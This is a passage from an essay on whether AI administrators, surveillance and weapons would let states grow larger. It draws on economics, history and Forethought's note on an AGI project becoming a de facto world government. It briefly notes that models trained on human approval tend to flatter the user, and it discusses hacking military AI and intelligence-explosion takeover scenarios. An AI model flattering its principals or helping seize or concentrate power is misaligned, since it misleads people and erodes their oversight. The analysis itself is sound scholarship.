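Opponents of a government can use cheap machines as well. Beraja and colleagues cite research showing that social media helped protest movements and populist parties in many countries. An AI agent could translate between peoples who live under the same ruler but speak different languages, or plan a march that avoids surveillance cameras. Amodei says that drones have been key to defending Ukraine against a larger army, and rebels in a distant province could buy many of the same parts.

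Whether governments or rebels gain may depend, as it did with Europe's railways, on whether the tools mainly connect subjects with one another or extend the state's reach. A government can shut down the internet, order phone companies to identify their customers and watch who buys drone parts. Rebels who used an AI service in a data centre would depend on its owner. They would be weaker still if a few people kept the best AI systems for themselves, as Forethought fears. Hadshar also describes a future in which many companies offer equally strong systems.

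People can't resist surveillance they don't notice. Pei thinks that most Chinese people are unaware of much of the surveillance, and that some accept it because it might prevent crime. Guo and Kostka likewise write in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that authoritarian states largely conceal digital control and use propaganda to make it seem normal. Chen and Zhan (2025) propose in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* that people's reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and on whether they know the state intends it for control. A camera may make no enemies until people learn what it is for, unlike an informant, who usually makes at least one by betraying a friend.

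If discontent spreads anyway, the state could run short of police before it runs short of surveillance capacity. Pei told Cheung that the Chinese system could be overwhelmed if the share of people who might become a threat rose from 1 percent to 2 percent, for example because many more people lost their jobs. With AI, the state could watch twice as many people by buying more computing, but it would still need twice as many police to arrest them.

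Autonomous weapons would remove that bottleneck but create a new weakness. The rebels of Petrograd had to win over the garrison regiment by regiment, but Hadshar notes that an attacker with much better hacking skills might break into many military AI systems at once and either disable them or turn them on their owner. Most rebels would lack such skills, but they would need to succeed only once.

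## What a central AI could know and coordinate

An empire with perfectly loyal administrators could still be too large to run well. A governor who wants what the ruler wants can report only what he knows and can put into words, and the ruler can act only on what he has time to take in. Shah had problems of this kind in mind when he doubted that differing aims were the main trouble with large organisations. If these problems grow faster than the number of provinces, they limit an empire's size however loyal its governors are.

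### Hayek on local knowledge

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could have that information. He accepted that experts can gather scientific knowledge in one place, but an economy also depends on knowing which machine stands idle, which ship is about to leave half empty and which merchant has stock to spare. Thousands of people each hold a little of this knowledge, and it soon goes out of date.

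Statistics lose much local knowledge because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Suppose a province harvests 10,000 sacks of grain and needs 9,000. The ruler sees a surplus of 1,000. But one of the province's two valleys has 7,000 sacks and needs 4,500, while the other has 3,000 and also needs 4,500, and snow is about to close the pass between them. The second valley will be 1,500 sacks short, and any carter who works that road could have told the ruler so.

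Hayek concluded that planners have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and can learn enough about it from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people who have never heard of the mine use less tin.

Hayek's argument concerns who should make economic decisions, and it sets no limit on how much territory one state can rule. An emperor can leave decisions about grain to local officials and traders. If the officials were loyal AI agents, this would be safe, and Hayek's objection would matter little to an empire. It would still apply to decisions that require comparing provinces, such as which frontier gets the only reserve army.

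### Moving local knowledge to the centre

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* assumes that local knowledge cannot be passed to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is making this less true. AI can read handwritten archives and old operating records. It can learn from recordings of experts at work, picking up skills they have never managed to explain. It also finds patterns, such as those in card fraud, that no person could list. Once knowledge is in a database or a trained model, the centre can copy it almost for free.

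The centre must also be able to use what it receives. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021) points out that civilisations before the information age faced limits on how much information they could process as well as on how much they could collect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model the processing limit with a centre that can follow only K of its N local units. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of people's efforts, and let α be the share of that value, without the multiplier, that a local manager could realise on his own. Central control is then sure to produce more than local control if

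λ > (N/K) · (1 + α·(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose an empire has 20 provinces, the centre can follow 5 of them, and α is 0.2. Coordination would have to make efforts almost five times as valuable before central control was sure to be worthwhile. If the centre could follow all 20, a gain of 22 percent would be enough. If the empire then grew to 100 provinces and the centre could still follow only 20, the threshold would rise to six times. In this model, size is a problem only when an empire outgrows its centre's capacity to process information, and a ruler could expand that capacity by buying computers.

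The model exaggerates the harm of overstretch, because it assumes that a province gets nothing from central control when the centre has no time for it. A real ruler would run the provinces he could follow and leave the others to their governors. The α in the formula also reflects human motives, since local managers in the model work harder when they own the assets they use. A loyal AI governor would work equally hard whether or not it owned them.

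AI's processing capacity is growing but still limited. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI models in 2025 could consider between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once. A hundred governors who each sent 50 pages a day would exceed that. Copies of the AI could summarise the reports, but each round of summaries would lose some information, as each link in a hierarchy does in Williamson's formula for control loss. Unlike an emperor, the centre could have a copy reread all the originals whenever a summary looked odd.

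Most of the evidence that computers centralise decisions comes from shops. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which kinds to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 its system was writing each store's replenishment orders. The four largest American retailers had under 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 percent now. Most of this happened before modern AI, and chains may have grown for other reasons too. A shop is also unusually easy to run from a distance because its till records every sale, while a ruler has no comparable record of something like a feud between two clans.

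Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI copes badly with rare situations on which it has little data, and that people are often better at reading a face or a voice, but they expect these exceptions to shrink. The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, objects that AI could also move knowledge from the center outward. Franchises rely heavily on headquarters' knowledge of marketing and supply, but a restaurant owner with a capable AI could forecast demand and manage stock without a parent company. Similarly, a province with its own AI lawyers, engineers and treasury staff would depend less on the capital. The province would first have to obtain such AI, and Goldfarb relies on a competitive market to spread it, which a ruler might not allow.

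### Bad news that people hide

Some local knowledge does not reach the centre because people withhold it. The governor in the first section lied about the hail, and subjects who fear punishment do not tell a ruler that they hate him. Political scientists see this as a basic weakness of autocracy, since the repression that protects a ruler also stops people from telling him what is going wrong.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes how officials in Wuhan withheld news of a SARS-like illness in late 2019. China had built an internet system for reporting diseases after the SARS epidemic of 2003, and it could have sent the news to Beijing in seconds. But local authorities did not want Beijing to know. They punished the doctor who first reported the illness, and the city kept announcing no new cases until its political meetings ended. An AI clerk would have had no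 career to protect, so it would presumably have filed the report.

Loyal AI officials would not make subjects more honest, however. In a hypothetical province, 40 percent of people are discontented and a quarter of them dare to say so, so the ruler's data show 10 percent discontent. After he has some critics arrested, discontent rises to 60 percent, but only one discontented person in ten now admits it, so the data show 6 percent. Software trained on these figures would infer that arrests reduce discontent and would recommend more of them. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

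Farrell and colleagues expect AI to harm autocracies. Software that learns from arrest records to identify likely dissidents will repeat the suspicions of the police who made the arrests. Democracies have the same problem, but people whom an algorithm treats unfairly can alert the government to the error by protesting, suing or voting. An autocrat who uses software to remove online complaints also loses one of his few honest sources of information. A 2013 study that they cite speculated that Chinese censors had left many complaints up for this reason.

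Their evidence is a set of cases, mostly from China, and does not measure whether governments that use more AI make worse decisions. They also wrote before language models came into wide use. A ruler could now have an AI interview millions of people, or compare what people say with what they buy and where they move. That would help until people learned what the AI was looking for. AI could also handle large volumes of information, such as the petitions that overwhelmed the Qing emperors.

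Rulers also choose advisers who tell them too little. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a theoretical model of dictatorship, describes a loop in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for the dictator. Like Egorov and Sonin's dictator, he then chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes more mistakes. An AI adviser that was both loyal and competent would remove this trade-off and break the loop, as long as it did not simply agree with him, as models trained on human approval tend to do.

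*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that a ruler who uses software to predict who is a threat must set a threshold for acting. If he sets it low, he punishes many harmless people and makes enemies, and if he sets it high, he misses real opponents. According to the article, China has swung between tightening and sudden loosening as a result. More accurate predictions would make both errors rarer, but a ruler would still have to choose between them.

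None of this depends much on an empire's size. The ruler of a small country can also frighten his subjects into silence, so the problem is more a reason to expect autocrats to govern badly, with or without AI, than to expect states to be small.

### Single agents and teams

Experiments on AI agents measure more directly how much is lost to coordination when nobody is stealing or lying. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams were arranged in four ways. In one, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked to one another, or did both. Each team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so it could not win just by working more.

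| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft world | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. They gained most in financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished in three steps. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every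 agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up steps that the team needed for the work.

Even teams whose members never communicated with each other used 58 percent more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) than a single agent. Teams with a coordinator used 285 percent more, and teams with both a coordinator and communication between members used 515 percent more. Checking helped somewhat, because a coordinator could catch an agent's mistake before it reached the final answer.

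*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running one model, built eight web applications, such as a shop and a library catalogue. Total tokens for the same application rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose. The comparison leaves out quality, and a larger team may build a better application.

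Coordination takes more work as agents are added, partly because n agents can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Eight agents make 28 pairs and 32 make 496. A hundred governors who all had to consult one another would make 4,950 pairs, but they would need only 100 links if each dealt only with the centre. Wu and colleagues tried such an arrangement, with specialised agents and a coordinator. It was competitive with existing systems in quality and used a similar number of tokens, but it was slower. A coordinator reduces the number of conversations, but everyone has to wait for one agent, much as Ming officials waited for an emperor who had to read everything.

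Some of this overhead comes from the models and some from the tasks. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 percent of a task's cases. Better models will pass that mark on more tasks, so they should need teams less often. The overhead per message may also fall, since the agents communicated in ordinary prose, which is an inefficient way for machines to exchange information. But a better model could not make dependent steps independent, though it might recognize that it should not split them among agents. The losses on planning appeared with all three companies' models, which also suggests that the structure of the task caused them.

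The evidence for this is still thin. The statistical formula Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explained only 37 percent of the variation in cases they had held back. The newest AI models they tested date from 2025, and a group of four agents is far smaller than an empire's administration. The 1,200 agents in the July incident at OpenAI shared discoveries and divided up work without an appointed coordinator.

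Most provincial government resembles the financial task. Officials can assess taxes in Gaul without waiting for a decision about Egypt, so a ruler could add provinces without adding much coordination. Fighting on two frontiers with one army is closer to the Minecraft task, and the experiments suggest that a single capable agent at the centre should do such work. Whether that agent could handle a hundred frontiers depends on its processing capacity. The teams' messages used up much of their fixed number of steps, a limit that a ruler with plenty of computing could avoid.

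### Settlements light-years apart

Beyond Earth, delay becomes an obstacle again because nothing travels faster than light. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give a round-trip lag of about 4 to 21 minutes between Earth and Mars, but that is roughly the time light takes to go one way. A vehicle on Mars therefore has to steer itself. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over 4 light-years away, so a settlement there would wait more than eight years for Earth to answer a question, and one 50 light-years away would wait a century.

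Human governors at such distances would be independent in practice, because no ruler could check on them or punish them in time. AI governors with the same aims would not need checking, and they could replace many messages by working out what the others would do. Suppose the AI governors of two settlements both want a third to receive exactly one shipment of spare parts, and each has an 80 percent chance of being able to send it. If each sends one whenever it can, the third settlement gets two shipments 64 percent of the time. If they agree beforehand that only the older settlement sends, the third gets exactly one 80 percent of the time. If they could consult each other first, the figure would be 96 percent. Shared goals and a rule fixed in advance achieve most of what messages would, but not all, because neither governor knows whether the other can send.

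A rule also helps only in situations that somebody foresaw. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that contracts remain incomplete even between machines, because nobody can list every contingency, and that separate AI agents may therefore need the right to decide for themselves. Suppose the founders told every settlement to look after its citizens, and one settlement later creates artificial minds that ask to become citizens. The founders' instructions may not settle whether to accept them. Copies of one AI would probably answer the same question the same way if they had the same evidence, but each settlement has its own history and evidence. If there were a 10 percent chance in each decade that two settlements would decide something fundamental differently, the chance that they still agreed after a century would be about 35 percent.

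The safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in*, such as resets and votes among copies, could keep the founders' aims intact in every settlement but could not ensure that distant copies applied those aims in the same way. A centre 50 light-years away would learn of the decision about citizenship 50 years late. Its ruling would take at least another 50 years to arrive, and by then the new citizens might outnumber the old ones.

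## Rivals, geography and secession

Even if every governor were a loyal AI agent and the centre could follow every province, people in different places would still want different laws, mountains would still slow armies, and a rival state might have equally good AI. The argument for a world state assumes that only the difficulty of administration keeps the world divided.

### The best size for a state with honest officials

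*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) models the size of states without agency costs. People live evenly spaced along a line, and each state rules a stretch of it from a government in the middle. Running a government costs a fixed amount, k, however many people it serves, so in a state of size s each person pays k/s. Public goods such as courts and schools are worth g to someone who lives next to the government, and each unit of distance takes away a share, a, of that value. Distance can mean kilometres or a difference of language, religion or opinion, so a person far from the government lives under laws that suit others better.

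People at the border live s/2 from the government, and the average person lives s/4 from it. The average cost per person is therefore

k/s + g·a·s/4

As the state grows, the tax in the first term falls and the loss from distance in the second term rises. The total is lowest where one more unit of size would save as much tax as it would add in distance, which means that k/s² = g·a/4. The best size is then

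s = 2√(k/(g·a))

In an invented example, 1,000 people live on each kilometre of a long road, and a government costs 400,000 sacks of grain a year. Its services are worth 10 sacks a year to a person next door, and 0.4 percent less, or 0.04 sacks, for each kilometre of distance. The best size is 2√(400/0.04), or 200 km. The cost, k, is in thousands of sacks because the size, s, is also in thousands of people.

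| Length of state | Tax per person | Average loss from distance | Total cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 200 km | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 250 km | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 400 km | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

In this example, every official is honest and every order arrives intact, but the best size is still much smaller than the whole road.

### Applying the model to AI

The two economists' model does not cover AI, but the following applies their formula to it. AI could raise the best size in some ways and lower it in others.

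AI could make the fixed cost of government, k, much smaller by doing the work of ministries, law drafters and tax offices. If k fell to a quarter of its old level, the best size in the example would fall from 200 km to 100 km, because a smaller population could afford a full government. If k fell to zero, every village would do best as a separate state. In the first section's example, cheaper government had the opposite effect and doubled the number of provinces worth ruling, because the cost that fell was the extra cost of each added province, which had kept large states from growing. AI would probably reduce both that cost and the fixed cost, which had kept small states from surviving.

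AI could also fit government more closely to each place by running schools and courts in every local language, adjusting taxes to each valley's harvest and drafting separate rules for towns and villages. This would answer Rousseau's complaint that one set of laws cannot suit different provinces. People far from the capital would then lose less by belonging to the state. If *a* fell to a quarter of its value while *k* stayed the same, the best size would rise from 200 km to 400 km.

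If k and a both fell to a quarter of their original values, the best size would not change, because only the ratio of k to a matters. If AI cut k by 80 percent and a by half, the best size would fall to about 126 km. In this model, then, whether AI favours large or small states depends on how much it cuts k relative to a.

AI might not reduce either cost very much. A large part of k may be the cost of an army, which AI clerks would not reduce. The other cost may remain high because a state cannot tailor everything. It has one ruler and one foreign policy, and it goes to war or stays at peace as a whole. Nationalists who want a government of their own people would still see a foreign capital as distant, however good its services. Tailoring might also make secession easier, since a province that already has its own laws and schools would have less to build after independence.

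### Why a cheaper union can break up

A state can break up even when its people would be better off on average if it stayed together. If the state in the example is 250 km long, the average person bears a cost of 4.1 sacks a year. Splitting it into two states of 125 km would raise that average to 4.45 sacks, so the union saves its 250,000 people 87,500 sacks a year.

That saving goes mainly to people near the capital. Someone at the old border pays 1.6 sacks in tax and loses 5 to distance, or 6.6 in total. After a split, he would pay 3.2 in tax and lose 2.5 to distance, or 5.7 in total. He would gain 0.9 sacks, as would everyone living at least 62.5 km from the old capital. Someone living next to the old capital would lose 4.1 sacks, because his tax would double and he would now live on a border. Everyone more than about 51 km from the old capital would gain something, and they make up 59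 percent of the population in each half. A majority on both sides would vote to separate, although the minority would lose more in total than the majority would gain.

People near the capital could pay the border regions to stay, and both groups would be better off than after a split. The 1995 version of *On the Number and Size of Nations* concludes that without a suitable scheme of this kind the world will have too many countries. Such payments are hard to arrange because border regions have reason to exaggerate their discontent, much as the governor exaggerated the hail. They also may not trust the centre to keep paying once they have given up the chance to leave. An AI with detailed records could estimate what each region needed, but the payments would still depend on whoever controlled the treasury.

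An autocrat would choose a larger state than voters would. Suppose one ruler acquires two neighbouring states of 200 km each and keeps the tax at 2 sacks. He needs one government instead of two and pockets the 400,000 sacks a year that this saves. His 400,000 subjects each lose another 2 sacks to distance on average, or 800,000 in total, but he bears none of that loss unless they revolt. If the subjects gained the vote, they would undo the merger. *On the Number and Size of Nations* therefore predicts that democratisation leads to secessions. Cheap automated policing would have the opposite effect, because a ruler with no reason to fear revolt could ignore how badly his government suited distant subjects.

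The model's prediction that closer economic integration leads to more countries has a more mixed record. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, report that the number of countries fell from 125 to 54 during the first wave of globalisation, between 1830 and 1914. The number has risen since 1950, as the model would predict, but the earlier fall suggests that a model that leaves out conquest may not reliably predict the effect of AI.

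In later work, the same economists also considered war. A large population can share the cost of defence, so people have more reason to tolerate a distant government when the world is dangerous. Alesina and Spolaore (1996), in *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*, conclude that countries should break up after the risk of international conflict falls. *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* adds that peace may save less money than people expect, because smaller countries may pay more per head for defence and face more regional conflicts. If AI weapons made neighbours more threatening, people might accept larger states than they would otherwise choose.

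### Enemies on one side or on several

The direction of a threat may matter as much as its strength. China had a single ruler for 1,008 of the years between AD 1 and 1800, while Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 in 1300. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, explain the difference by where invaders came from. Before 1800, all the major invasions of China came from the north, where mounted nomads lived on the Eurasian steppe. Mountains, rainforest and ocean protected its other sides. Europe faced weaker enemies from more directions, including Vikings from the north, Magyars from the east and Arabs from the south.

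In their model, an army loses strength in proportion to the square of its distance from the capital, and its cost rises with the square of its strength. In an invented example of the model, a region is 1,000 km long and yields 1,200 sacks a year. An army loses 1 unit of strength 100 km from its capital, 4 units at 200 km and 25 at 500 km. An army of strength M costs M² sacks.

Suppose a strong enemy attacks at one end, and holding that frontier takes a strength of 30. An empire with its capital 200 km away needs an army of 34, which costs 1,156 sacks, and it can just afford this. If the region were split into two equal states, the frontier state would need the same army but have only 600 sacks, so it would fail to hold the frontier.

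Now suppose weaker enemies attack at both ends, and holding each frontier takes a strength of 20. An empire with its capital in the middle needs an army of 45, which costs 2,025 sacks, far more than it has. Two states with capitals 200 km from their own frontiers each need an army of 24, which they can afford at 576 sacks each. But if better transport cut the loss of strength over distance to a quarter of what it was, the empire's army would cost only about 689 sacks, and defending one state would cost less than defending two. Ko and colleagues likewise find that two-sided threats favour division only if armies lose strength quickly over distance.

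The empire in the example could also have survived by stationing an army of 24 at each end, at a total cost of 1,152 sacks. The model excludes this option because Ko and colleagues assume that an empire has only one capital. They say their results would be the same if it had regional bases but needed a dominant central army to stop the regional armies from breaking away. Rome had this problem with its frontier generals. Their explanation of Europe's division therefore relies partly on an agency cost, and would be much weaker if commanders could never rebel. AI generals might let one state defend several frontiers as cheaply as several states could.

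Ko and colleagues studied the effect of nomadic attacks using a decade-by-decade record of Chinese history from 220 BC to 1839. China was slightly less likely to have a single government in the decade of an attack, but more likely to have one in the next decade. In the long run, each additional attack per decade went with a rise of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the probability of unity. The average decade had 2.5 attacks. The relationship held when they allowed for weather, which may have caused both raids and political changes, and for the possibility that nomads attacked more often when China was weak. When they used droughts and floods to isolate raids that Chinese politics could not have caused, the estimate rose to about 20 points, but they advise caution because droughts could affect unity in other ways.

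They could not run the same test for Europe because the available counts of states are a century apart. Their argument about Europe depends on cases such as Charlemagne's empire, which declined while his successors were fighting Vikings, Magyars and Muslim armies. They acknowledge that this does not explain why the number of European states kept rising after 1100, when these outside threats had receded. They suggest that early division had by then allowed independent cities and a powerful Church to develop, and that these resisted any would-be emperor.

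The locations of capitals fit their theory better than the idea that rulers chose capitals for ease of administration. Chang'an and Beijing, both close to the northern frontier, served as capital for more than 80% of the years in which China was united, although a central city would have put rulers nearer their officials and taxpayers. Roman emperors also left Rome for cities nearer the frontiers as the threats grew.

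### Mountains and farmland

Jared Diamond argued in the 1990s that mountains, forests and a ragged coastline kept Europe divided. Critics replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea by simulating conquest on a map. The simulation divides the world's land outside Antarctica into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 km, about a day's walk, using data on farmland, climate and ruggedness for each. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs in five-year steps until AD 1500.

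Wars are more likely over fertile land. The chance of winning depends on the total farmland each state controls, and rough, hot or cold ground makes it more likely that neither side wins. Suppose one state has 60 units of farmland and its enemy has 40. On easy ground, the larger state takes the disputed hexagon 60 percent of the time and the smaller one 40 percent. On ground as rugged as the roughest tenth of hexagons, those chances fall by two thirds, to 20 and 13 percent, and neither side gains anything in the other 67 percent of wars.

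The index of unity is the sum of the squares of each state's share of a region's land. It is 1 if a single state holds everything and 0.2 if five equal states divide the region. Across 30 simulation runs, the index for China passed 0.5 around AD 500 and approached 1 by 1500. Europe's was still as low as 0.2 at the end. China's mountains lie mostly in the south and west, around a large fertile plain in the north, and whoever united the plain could overwhelm the rest. Europe's mountains separate several productive regions of similar size.

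Removing one cause at a time shows how much each contributes:

- With equally fertile land everywhere but real terrain, the result was almost the same as before.
- With no obstacles from terrain, climate or sea but real farmland, China still united first. Europe followed a few centuries later, when an empire from the east conquered the west.
- With equal farmland and no obstacles, the two regions united at about the same pace.

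Either terrain or the location of good farmland was therefore enough to unite China earlier than Europe. The simulation also reproduces some of what happened after Rome fell. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues started it from the map of AD 250 and let states suffer random crises, a Roman Empire that collapsed never re-formed, whereas China reunited after every collapse.

The simulation does not rely on corrupt tax collectors, so it is a serious rival to the administrative explanation. But size is still a disadvantage in it, because border hexagons can secede and are more likely to do so when the state has a long frontier, which the model assumes is harder to monitor and control. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues set this risk low so that secession would not be the main cause of Europe's division. Even so, a state covering Europe would have to conquer about 90 hexagons every 250 years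 to replace those it lost, compared with about 22 for a state covering China. The version without obstacles also removes the risk of secession, so it cannot show how much of the effect of mountains comes from stopping armies and how much from protecting rebels.

The simulation also fails to produce anything like the Mongol Empire, and its first version put large states in sub-Saharan Africa and the eastern United States, where no states that large existed before 1500. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues corrected the second error by allowing for tropical disease, Africa's late start and the slow spread of maize, but adjustments made after comparing the results with history are weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

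### Why nothing like Rome returned

Rome is the hardest case for any theory that geography divided Europe, because it ruled much of the continent for centuries. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Scheidel asks why the empire appeared and why nothing like it came back. According to Reason magazine's review, he thinks a region's tendency to form empires depends mainly on geography, above all on how close it is to the steppes and deserts of Eurasia. China was the most prone to empire, western Europe was much less prone, and the Middle East and South Asia were in between.

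Koyama (2020), in *A Review Essay of Escape From Rome*, reports Scheidel's view that Rome's rise had so many favourable causes that it was relatively likely, but that after its fall any later empire was very unlikely to dominate Europe. The simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, including Koyama, supports only the second claim. It produced large Mediterranean empires only when Rome had both better farmland and a military advantage, and even these empires did not regularly cross the Alps. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues therefore regard Rome's empire as historical luck. They also found that adding the steppe made China unite slightly faster but did not change the main result, which suggests that the steppe matters less than Scheidel or Ko and colleagues believe.

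In *Review of Escape from Rome*, Turchin (2020) separates proximate causes, such as military ones, from the geography and ecology that shape them. Administration could also be a proximate cause shaped by geography, since a ruler can watch his governors more easily when his territory lies around one fertile plain than when his provinces lie behind mountain ranges.

Geography has one clear advantage over the administrative explanation. Chinese and European rulers both had slow letters and unreliable governors, yet China reunited repeatedly and Europe did not, so these shared problems alone cannot explain the difference. Administrative skill did differ, however, and may have contributed. Ko and colleagues note that Chinese historians often attribute the shorter periods of division after about AD 1000 to stronger institutions, such as the civil service examinations, which weakened the great aristocratic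 families. The examinations took centuries of unified rule to perfect, so unity may have produced good administration as well as resulted from it.

These barriers are not permanent. Drones can cross the Alps, and a state that buys its food abroad does not depend on one fertile plain. If machines made every frontier as easy to attack as flat ground, the simulation without obstacles suggests that Europe would eventually unite. But Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues left alliances out of the simulation because including them would have made the computing unmanageable. They expect that alliances would strengthen the contrast between a divided Europe and a united China. States with similar resources, as in Europe, can ally against the strongest, while the neighbours of a state that is far ahead, as in north China, tend to give in. Whether AI would unite the world may therefore depend on how evenly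 AI is spread among states.

### One state with much better AI

If loyal AI administrators were available to everyone, they would not favour any one state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished research note, considers the opposite case, in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes a world government without anyone planning it.

The note assumes that developers can make AI systems pursue the aims they choose. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say over those aims. If the AGI then improves itself very quickly, in an intelligence explosion, the project soon has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Forethought calls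 these examples speculative. Nobody could force the project to share its power, though it could choose to.

The outcome depends on three features of the intelligence explosion. Suppose, for example, that two projects improve at the same pace and one is six months ahead.

- Speed: if AI doubles in capability once a year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, although it is still only six months ahead.
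- Scale: if progress stops after three doublings, the leader is never more than eight times as capable, and the follower reaches the same level six months later.
- Concentration: if the leader depends on outsiders for chips or research, or a rival can copy its methods, the gap might shrink to one month. Even with monthly doublings, the leader would then be only twice as capable.

Boulding's formula can be used to estimate how such gaps could move borders. With the distance and rate of loss from the earlier example, two powers that each have a strength of 100 at home meet halfway. If one becomes 1.4 times as strong, the border moves about 200 km towards its rival. It can take the rival's capital only if it becomes more than twice as strong. A small lead in AI would thus make a state larger, but the state would need a large lead to absorb a rival that had been its equal. This calculation crudely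 treats AI capability as armed strength, when a country with nuclear weapons may deter a far stronger attacker.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state has more armed force and can monitor it and take it over. A project run by one government would not face that check, but other countries could demand the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) by threatening war or refusing to supply parts essential for making chips. Such threats would be less likely to work against a group of allied governments, which would have more armed force, fewer potential enemies and perhaps control of the whole chip supply chain.

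The note recommends a coalition of democratic governments because several governments could stop any one of them from becoming a dictatorship. It argues that letting every country vote would add little by comparison. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people gains eight orders of magnitude, whereas going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds about one. But this comparison doesn't measure whether the people left out would accept being ruled. In Alesina and Spolaore's terms, most of the world's people would live far from the government and would still want to secede.

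The coalition would also have internal problems. If countries voted according to their population, one could take control by creating digital citizens faster than the others. Forethought therefore proposes fixed voting shares and an agreement to renegotiate the whole arrangement after some years. It concedes that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed. Members whose populations had grown would then have a reason to leave.

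AI progress may instead meet bottlenecks, while competitors soon catch up and existing governments adapt. Forethought lists this among the possible outcomes but does not estimate how likely each is. It considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but says that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated one would be. Its case for a single winner is that the evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is extremely fast, sustained and concentrated.

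If several states had similar AI, removing agency costs would not unite them. Competition might push each to adopt AI administrators, as Wei Dai expected, and each might grow by absorbing weaker neighbours. But under Boulding's formula, the boundary between two equally strong powers would still fall halfway between them, however easily they could send orders and troops, and other states could ally against any that pulled ahead. The result could be a few very large states, each perhaps better governed than any past empire but unable to conquer the rest.

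Rivals might also behave differently if they expected a single winner. Forethought warns that countries outside the leading project might steal its weights, cut corners on safety to catch up or bomb its facilities. It proposes giving them a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Those assurances would have to bind a government that expected soon to be stronger than everyone else combined. Myerson's captains had the same difficulty with a leader they could not remove.
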